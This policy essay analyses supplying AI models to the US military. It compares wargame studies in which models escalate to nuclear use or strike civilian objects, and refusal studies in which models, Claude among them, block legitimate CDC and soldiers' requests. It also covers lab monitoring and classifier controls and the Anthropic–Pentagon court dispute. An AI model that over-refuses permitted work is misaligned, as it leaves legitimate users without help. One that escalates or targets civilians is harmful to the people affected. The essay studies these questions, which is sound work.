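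The figures for tactical use correspond to 12, 11 and 9 out of 14 appearances, so chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's own behavior differed much more between games with and without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would not have seen how it behaved when time was limited.

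Payne's games also give a rough idea of how well the models judged their opponents. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale of up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But in one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning and, in its written reasoning, took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

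A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite about Claude. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using a nuclear weapon, and no other model did so in more than 2% of its answers.

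Threats were more common. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. The most restrained model on this measure therefore did not come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The share varied more by the country being advised than by model. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The answers were also unstable, matching across all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts.

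Claude used tactical nuclear weapons more often than any other model in one study and never recommended nuclear use in the other. The studies tested different versions of Claude on different tasks. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a long contest, while those tested by Jensen and colleagues played advisers answering a single multiple-choice question. Because the results depend so heavily on the task, neither study can establish which lab is safer.

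### Choosing targets and knowing the law

The choice of model seems to matter more in targeting. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to attack. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A difference of that size in real operations would make q large. The models also accepted more expected civilian casualties per strike as the conflicts went on, so a short test would have understated the danger.

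Drinkall tested only one model from each developer, and other work ranks the developers differently. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B were among the most escalatory models in its foreign policy scenarios. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

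Models from most developers answer questions about the legal rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. One question described a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

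GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both scored 95.4%. The three Claude models in the test, all from Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku line, scored between 92.1% and 93.3%. But GPT-4o was also one of the models that attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's simulations, so a model that scores well on the rules may still break them when choosing targets.

### Refusals and the CDC

Refusals are the most visible sign of a lab's caution. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that soldiers might legitimately ask and a model might refuse. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6%, Grok 4 answered 42.1% and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% without reasoning first and 16.6% with reasoning.

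The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unfit for soldiers. The veterans also picked questions likely to provoke refusals, so the rates are probably much higher than in daily use. On the textbook questions in *ARMOR 2025*, refusals were rare. Even so, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals measure a lab's concern for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress safety, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered eleven times as many questions as GPT-5.2, and slightly more than xAI's Grok 4.

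Caution can also block proper use. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A disease agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and safeguards meant to stop misuse will probably block some of its questions too. The District Court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly when defending the ban on Anthropic.

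Safeguards designed for the public may suit vetted staff badly because so few of their requests are harmful. As a rough illustration, suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will stop about 9 harmful ones and 500 legitimate ones. The filter is worth having only if a harmful request does at least 55 times or so as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a question about how insurgents hide roadside bombs probably doesn't when it comes from a soldier who has to find them.

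Refusals also don't prevent harm that comes from ordinary requests. No sensible filter would block an intelligence analyst's request for a summary of documents about an enemy naval base.

### Labs and versions compared

In most of these tests, results differ no more between labs than between versions of one lab's model or between two ways of running the same model.

| Measure | Gap between labs | Gap within one lab |
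|---|---|---|
| Escalation score (Rivera and colleagues) | 5.0 points (GPT-4 and Claude 2) | 11.1 points (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) |
| Games with tactical nuclear use (Payne) | 22 percentage points (Claude and GPT-5.2) | 83 percentage points (GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline) |
| Legal questions correct (Johns and colleagues) | 4.5 percentage points (best models of seven developers) | 5.8 percentage points (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
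| Military questions answered (FitzGerald and colleagues) | 42.4 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) | 41.5 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning) |

Refusals are a partial exception, because the developer does predict them to some extent. All of OpenAI's models answered few of the veterans' questions, while both Claude models answered around 40% or more. The comparison of legal knowledge is between current models and old ones, so it exaggerates the gap a buyer would face today.

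One model may still be safer than another, but a maker's reputation is a poor guide to which one. A lab would have to test each release in its intended job and repeat the comparison whenever a rival released a new model. xAI is the most important rival in the argument because Altman named it as the company likely to accept any terms. Of the studies in the table, only the one on refusals included xAI's model, Grok.

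### Can any general-purpose model meet the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and colleagues raise an objection that applies to every lab. In safety-critical fields such as aviation, engineers state what a system is for and how often it may fail, then produce evidence that it stays within that limit. The AI Now Institute argues that nobody can evaluate a military AI system "in the abstract", apart from a specific use, and that the tests AI developers use have little bearing on safety-critical work. Company secrecy and military classification also keep independent engineers from checking the evidence. The institute therefore supports a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide enough evidence.

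On this view, a general-purpose model is especially hard to approve because its makers did not design it for any one task. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker focused on such models' role in surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf and Myers West have also argued that the labs' safety rhetoric lowers the standard.

The standard is demanding because it takes many trials to establish a low error rate. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The best models tested on *ARMOR 2025* got nearly 5% of its 519 questions wrong, and even a perfect score would leave open an error rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, a model would make about 12 errors in 2,000 strikes, roughly the number of strikes Maven supported in four days of the Iran war. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to one in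 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error, under conditions like those of real use.

Defenders of military AI can reply that people do not meet this standard either. Officers misread images and rely on old files even without software, so the useful comparison is between a unit with the model and one without it. Many uses, such as searching regulations, are not safety-critical. And if the customer will buy some model regardless of what the engineers say, choosing the less dangerous of two unproven models still reduces harm.

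This reply is logically valid, so the assurance argument does not refute the second premise. But the size of the difference is still unknown. A lab has no basis for claiming that its model does 20% less harm if nobody has measured either model in the job.

The comparison with human performance needs evidence too. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The number of strikes also matters. If AI halves the share of strikes that go wrong but leads an army to carry out four times as many strikes, twice as many will go wrong.

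### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the toll at 157 and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, although press reports say its investigators concluded that American forces were probably responsible.

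The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the entry.

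There are conflicting accounts of AI's role in the Iran war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture and proposed how to carry out strikes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others said people had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war. In that account, AI mainly helped find unknown or moving targets, and Claude scanned and summarized documents within Maven. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

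Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, which Bloomberg reported on in September, blamed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). These accounts are partly compatible, because software that works correctly will still recommend outdated targets if its database is outdated. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

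Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a system that recommends targets to an officer, however little time the officer has to check them. The red line therefore offered no protection in this case. A supplier that does not know whether its model was involved also cannot correct any mistakes the model made.

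The military itself may not always know whether AI was involved in a strike. Airwars reported that the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved in the Iraq strikes, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

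Nothing in the public accounts suggests that ChatGPT or Grok would have done better or worse than Claude with the same outdated record. A well-calibrated model might have warned that the satellite images were seven years old. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have revealed the school, but whether a model can run one depends on how the military set it up. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), so its commanders evidently think software can catch such mistakes.

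One strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. That would require comparing how often targets are wrongly chosen with and without Maven. The strike does show that having a person approve each target is not enough to prevent a disaster.

If the Pentagon's findings confirm that old records and missing staff were the main causes, m was low in this case. If m were 0.1, model behavior would account for 10% of the harm, and a model that avoided half of that would still leave 95% of the total. Even if supplying that model had no other harmful effects, it would reduce harm only if rivals would otherwise take over more than 95% of the work. The value of m would be much higher for fully autonomous weapons, where no person checks the model's choice, but Anthropic refuses to supply its models for that use.

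## What a supplier can control after delivery

Supplying a careful lab's model could reduce harm, even if the model is no safer than its rivals', if the lab controls how the military uses it. The lab can train limits into the model, filter requests, monitor use, write limits into the contract, send its own staff, or withdraw the model. Most of the public evidence about these controls comes from two lawsuits over the Pentagon's ban on Claude. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic could and could not do once Claude Gov was running on military systems. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a parallel ban and seemed to describe Anthropic as having much more control.

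### Limits trained into the model

The effects of training stay with a model after delivery. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow broader principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. A refusal learned in training doesn't require a connection to Anthropic, so it works even on a classified network that the company cannot see.

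Training a model to refuse requests works best when the harm is clear from the request itself. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a request to merge two lists of phone locations looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people at a protest in Ohio. The model usually has only the user's description to judge by, and a user can split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Training is therefore better at blocking dangerous content than dangerous purposes, and Anthropic's two red lines are both about purposes.

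The customer can also reject a model because of the limits the lab has trained into it. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude, so it can turn down one that refuses too often. A trained limit lasts only if the customer accepts it or fails to notice it. Lawfare reports that the government defended the ban by citing distrust of Anthropic and concern about undisclosed guardrails in the company's products.

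### Filters and monitoring

A live filter checks each request or answer and can block it. Claude Gov has no such filter, only a monitor that produces risk scores Anthropic cannot see. The scores might help a Pentagon supervisor who chose to look at them, but they give Anthropic no control.

OpenAI promises much more control. It says it will run and update its own classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and forbidden ones, and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI also wrote that other labs had weakened their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov largely confirm this for Anthropic.

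According to the District Court, however, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He wrote it on the day the Pentagon dropped his company and signed a deal with OpenAI.

Monitoring is better suited to catching mass surveillance, which needs many queries, than a single disastrous decision. If OpenAI's staff reviewed one in every 1,000 sessions at random and always recognized a forbidden use, they would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one session from a surveillance program that used the model in 1,000 sessions, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing a forbidden use that took one session. If they recognized only one forbidden session in ten, their chance of catching the surveillance program would fall to about 10%. Classifiers can check every session, but they too have to recognize a forbidden purpose from the text.

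OpenAI also argues that running its models only in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This rules out a drone that carries its own copy of ChatGPT and keeps working when an enemy jams its radio, but it does not clearly rule out a system in which a model in a data center picks the target and sends the order over a network. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could be used to identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch a strike, and none of those steps requires the model to be inside the weapon.

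### Limits in the contract

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work always included its two red lines. The District Court called these terms "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model. If a unit had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, a whistleblower or a business partner.

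The Pentagon wanted to leave little room for stronger supplier control after delivery. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

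The second episode followed the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and media reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro operation. Michael wrote that the questioning "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The District Court noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

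A lab that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask them, and in this case the lab's questions were used as part of the evidence against it. But if a lab doesn't ask, it may not find out how its model was used. Months after the Minab strike, Amodei still did not know what part Claude had played in it.

A usage policy can have some effect even without enforcement. Government lawyers and contractors generally try to follow their contracts, and a written ban gives an uneasy official a reason to say no. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove the wording, so it evidently thought the wording mattered.

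### Staff and withdrawal

OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", in addition to its cleared engineers. People on site can learn things that a filter would miss, such as what a project is for. But they can discuss classified work only with colleagues who have clearance and a need to know, which may exclude most of the people who decide company policy. OpenAI's published language does not specify whether its staff can stop a use they think is forbidden. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that layers of opacity would severely hinder efforts to understand what military AI does in war, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

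Withdrawal is the last resort. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, and because it runs part of the system, doing so would presumably disable the service as well. But the District Court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, so withdrawal would have depended on its partners and the Pentagon removing the software. An installed model also keeps working as it falls behind newer ones, which gives the customer time to find a substitute.

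The government may also refuse to let a supplier withdraw. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, distinguished between two demands he could have made under the act, one for the same model without the contract terms and one for a version retrained to remove its safety restrictions. The second raises the question of whether the law can force a company to provide a product it does not currently make. Limits trained into the model may therefore be harder for the government to remove by law than limits written into the contract.

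### How both courts can be right

In March 2026 Michael justified the ban by arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company had no such access, and by the summer the government had stopped defending the claim. The District Court found that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it.

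The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". This is compatible with the lower court's findings, because a model can refuse a request as a result of training done months earlier, without anyone at Anthropic knowing about the request.

The appeals court also wrote about "government users", a broader group than military users of Claude Gov. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Claude Gov may also have refused some requests, since Anthropic claims only that it refuses less often.

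The main difference between the two courts is that the District Court focused on the model already installed, while the D.C. Circuit was also concerned with future versions. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions.

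The courts also applied different laws. The law before the District Court concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this second test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", so openly declared safety limits could meet it. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

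Together, the findings suggest that Anthropic had real influence over which requests future versions of Claude would carry out, but almost none over what the military did with the version it had. Influence over future versions works slowly, and the customer can easily test for it. It would not have helped Anthropic stop a particular operation.

If the majority's reading stands, it also creates a problem for OpenAI. A supplier that runs live filters and can update them can deny a function more directly than Anthropic ever could, and more effective controls may give the Pentagon more reason to treat a supplier as a risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

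### "Any lawful use" and the gaps in the law

The Pentagon began asking Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions in fall 2025, during negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two red lines. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a section of his AI strategy memorandum subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had 180 days to write this demand into its AI contracts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by longform.social.

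Under such a clause, US law sets the only limits, and the Pentagon's lawyers are usually the first to interpret it. The law leaves a lot unsettled about both uses that Anthropic refused to permit.

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. The directive, reissued in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". "Appropriate" judgment could mean approving every shot, or it could mean deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must approve most new systems before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

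For surveillance, the gap concerns data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. But data brokers collect similar records from apps and sell them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it.

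According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that letting AI analyze huge amounts of purchased data could amount to mass surveillance of Americans and that US law does not prohibit it. When agents had to read the records themselves, the time this took limited how many people they could follow. A model removes most of that limit without any change in the law.

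A promise to obey the law therefore does not rule out either use. Amodei made this complaint about the Pentagon's compromise offers. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that the Pentagon had not agreed to Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way", and that its spokesman had repeated the demand for all lawful use the day before.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected, and says it kept the same red lines. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's limits were weaker or, at worst, "completely toothless", because Hegseth had just refused those limits to Anthropic.

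The contract language that OpenAI published allows use "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, this bans only what some other rule already bans. The clause is narrower than the stated red line it is meant to protect, which is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. This matters because Directive 3000.09 refers to appropriate human judgment and does not require human control of each attack.

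The original wording on surveillance had the same weakness. It required intelligence work to comply with the Constitution and a list of existing laws, and it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, TechRadar reported.

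On March 2, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a clause against "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment also covers deliberate tracking through purchased personal data. It goes beyond existing law, since it forbids a use that Jain described as legal, and is broader in one respect than Anthropic's red line, which covers only mass surveillance.

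Critics then turned to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what they mean for information about Americans that is incidentally included in large datasets. An analyst looking for a foreign agent might have a model search the movements of every phone in a city. Most of those phones belong to Americans, but the analyst could claim not to have intended to track them.

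OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the clause on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without a date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the two sides could disagree about which version applied, and they would probably have to settle the dispute in private.

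### The four suppliers compared

Less is known about what Google and xAI agreed to, though xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth's directive also covers Google's contracts, but a contract can include the required clause and still add other promises, as OpenAI's does.

| Supplier | Limits on use | Where the model runs | Who can check | If the customer breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
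| Anthropic (before the ban) | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Partners' platforms, including classified ones | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with added terms on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and high-stakes decisions | Cloud only | OpenAI, through its filters and cleared staff | OpenAI says it could end the contract |
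| Google | "Any lawful use" under the January directive; other terms unclear | GenAI.mil, among other systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Accepted the Pentagon's terms | GenAI.mil, among other systems | Unclear | Unclear |

On paper, Anthropic had the clearer ban on autonomous weapons, while OpenAI has the better means of checking compliance. A supplier with both would have a stronger claim to control than either company. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters may also conflict with a contract for all lawful purposes. The published terms do not specify whether OpenAI or the customer must give way if a filter blocks a legal request.

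The value of any such limit depends on how much of the total harm comes from the forbidden uses. Suppose they account for 5% of the harm a lab's model would do in military use, and the lab's controls prevent half of that harm. The total then falls by 2.5%. If the models are otherwise equally safe and supplying has no harmful side effects, it reduces harm only when the replacement rate is above 97.5%.

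That estimate is still too high, because a customer with several suppliers can take the forbidden work elsewhere. If rivals pick up 90% of the uses that the lab blocks, total expected harm falls by only 0.25%. If mass surveillance and autonomous weapons account for 80% of the expected harm, the reduction would be 40% before the work moves to rivals and 4% after. So even a lab with excellent controls prevents little harm on its own if the customer can easily use a model without them.

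### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon rejects the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that it is good for a supplier to have control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that only the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces. The D.C. Circuit majority made the same point more calmly, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

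The argument also has supporters outside government. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* asks what standard should decide which uses are acceptable, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Amodei is not elected or accountable to the public, and a different executive might impose limits that Anthropic's admirers would hate. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

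Anthropic first replies that refusing to sell on certain terms is different from controlling the army. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and that the company never challenged this. The government can buy from someone else or build its own system. The District Court agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor. On this view, elected officials decide what the military does, but they have no general right to any particular company's help.

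The second reply is that a manufacturer knows its product's faults. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. Likewise, an engine maker does not usurp the air force's authority by saying that its engine will fail above a certain temperature.

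This reply works well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough, but it works less well for surveillance. Anthropic's main objection there was political. It said that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. It also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but a model that did the job perfectly would make the political problem worse. A company may refuse on political grounds, as a person may, but its engineering knowledge gives it no special authority on the political question.

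The democratic objection is also weak on surveillance, because it treats the defense secretary's contract terms as the will of the voters. Congress has not addressed whether AI may search bought records of everyone's movements. A supplier that refuses to help with such a program therefore overrides no law, and it may give legislators more time to write one. Brown, whose company had signed the deal, said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

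The strength of the objection depends on how a lab enforces its limits. It is weakest against terms that the lab states before the sale, which the customer can reject. Henderson relied on this distinction in her dissent, writing that the law was not meant to reach "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contractor's restrictions. The objection is much stronger against a hidden limit, or against a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle. A general who learns mid-operation that the software will not work has no time to find another supplier, and soldiers may die because a company changed its mind.

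Anyone who fully accepts the Pentagon's position that a company should have no say over lawful uses has to give up part of the case for supplying. They cannot cite the careful lab's control after delivery as a reason to prefer that lab to xAI. The lab's remaining advantages would be a safer model and whatever influence it has as an adviser.

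## Does supplying the military give a lab bargaining power?

The fourth premise of the argument is that a lab gains influence over the military by supplying it. Some influence is just advice, which the customer can ignore. Leverage is a stronger form of influence, in which a supplier can change a customer's conduct because the customer would lose something if the supplier left. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of leverage so far, because each side wanted something the other refused and each could hurt the other by ending the relationship.

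### A bargaining model

In the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, what each side gets depends on what it would be left with if the talks failed. Let L_C be the customer's loss if the existing deal ends, and L_L the lab's loss. If the two sides are equally good at bargaining and can trade money or favors, they share the benefit of avoiding a breakdown equally. Compared with the existing deal, the terms then shift in the lab's favor by

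(L_C − L_L) / 2

If the result is negative, the terms shift toward the customer.

Suppose the customer loses $50 million for each month it goes without a comparable model. At first only one lab has the clearances for classified work, and replacing it would take 18 months. Other suppliers then get clearances, and the delay falls to six months and later to one. Meanwhile the lab hires staff for government work and contractors build products on its model, so the lab has more and more to lose.

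| Stage | Customer's loss | Lab's loss | Shift in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleared supplier | $900 million | $100 million | $400 million toward the lab |
| A second supplier | $300 million | $300 million | None |
| Several suppliers | $50 million | $500 million | $225 million toward the customer |
| Several suppliers, and the customer can impose a $2 billion penalty | $50 million | $2.5 billion | $1,225 million toward the customer |

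A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to divide than a sum of money. Suppose removing the ban is worth $200 million to the customer. The customer will accept the ban as long as losing the lab would cost more than that, which is true in the first two rows and false in the last two. A lab that values the ban at $1 billion would keep it in every row but the last. A lab that would not give up the ban at any price will still lose the customer once other suppliers are ready.

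The customer also controls how long the first stage lasts, because it decides who gets a clearance. Being the only supplier gives a lab leverage, but it also gives the customer a reason to find other suppliers.

The calculation leaves out the customer's other negotiations. A military that buys from many companies may accept a loss to punish one of them, so that the others give in without resisting. It could then gain far more from winning than the disputed use is worth.

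### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organization that is going wrong, from voice, which means staying and trying to change it. He wrote mainly about customers and members, but a supplier has the same choice. Hirschman argued that organizations listen more to critics who could leave. However, if leaving is too easy, the critics who care most leave first, and few remain to complain.

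Hirschman also described how voice can fail, using the example of US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. They stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the government, and the worse the policy became, the more necessary their presence seemed. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. A safety-focused lab could reason itself into the same position, since each more dangerous use of AI is another reason to have a careful supplier involved. A lab can partly protect itself by deciding in advance what would make it leave, and Anthropic's two red lines served that purpose.

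### From the first sales to the ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for about two years they accepted Anthropic's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon saw the restrictions as a security risk in that period. Business grew quickly in 2025, with Claude Gov in March and the agreement worth up to $200 million in July. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

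This fits the first row of the table, where the customer has much more to lose than the lab. But it is also possible that the Pentagon did not yet want to do anything the restrictions would prevent.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its limits, but Anthropic would not give up its two red lines. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The court described these private talks as consistently respectful. Public statements were harsher. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies.

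Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes the supplier from certain defense work. He also threatened to stop Anthropic from working with any other agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

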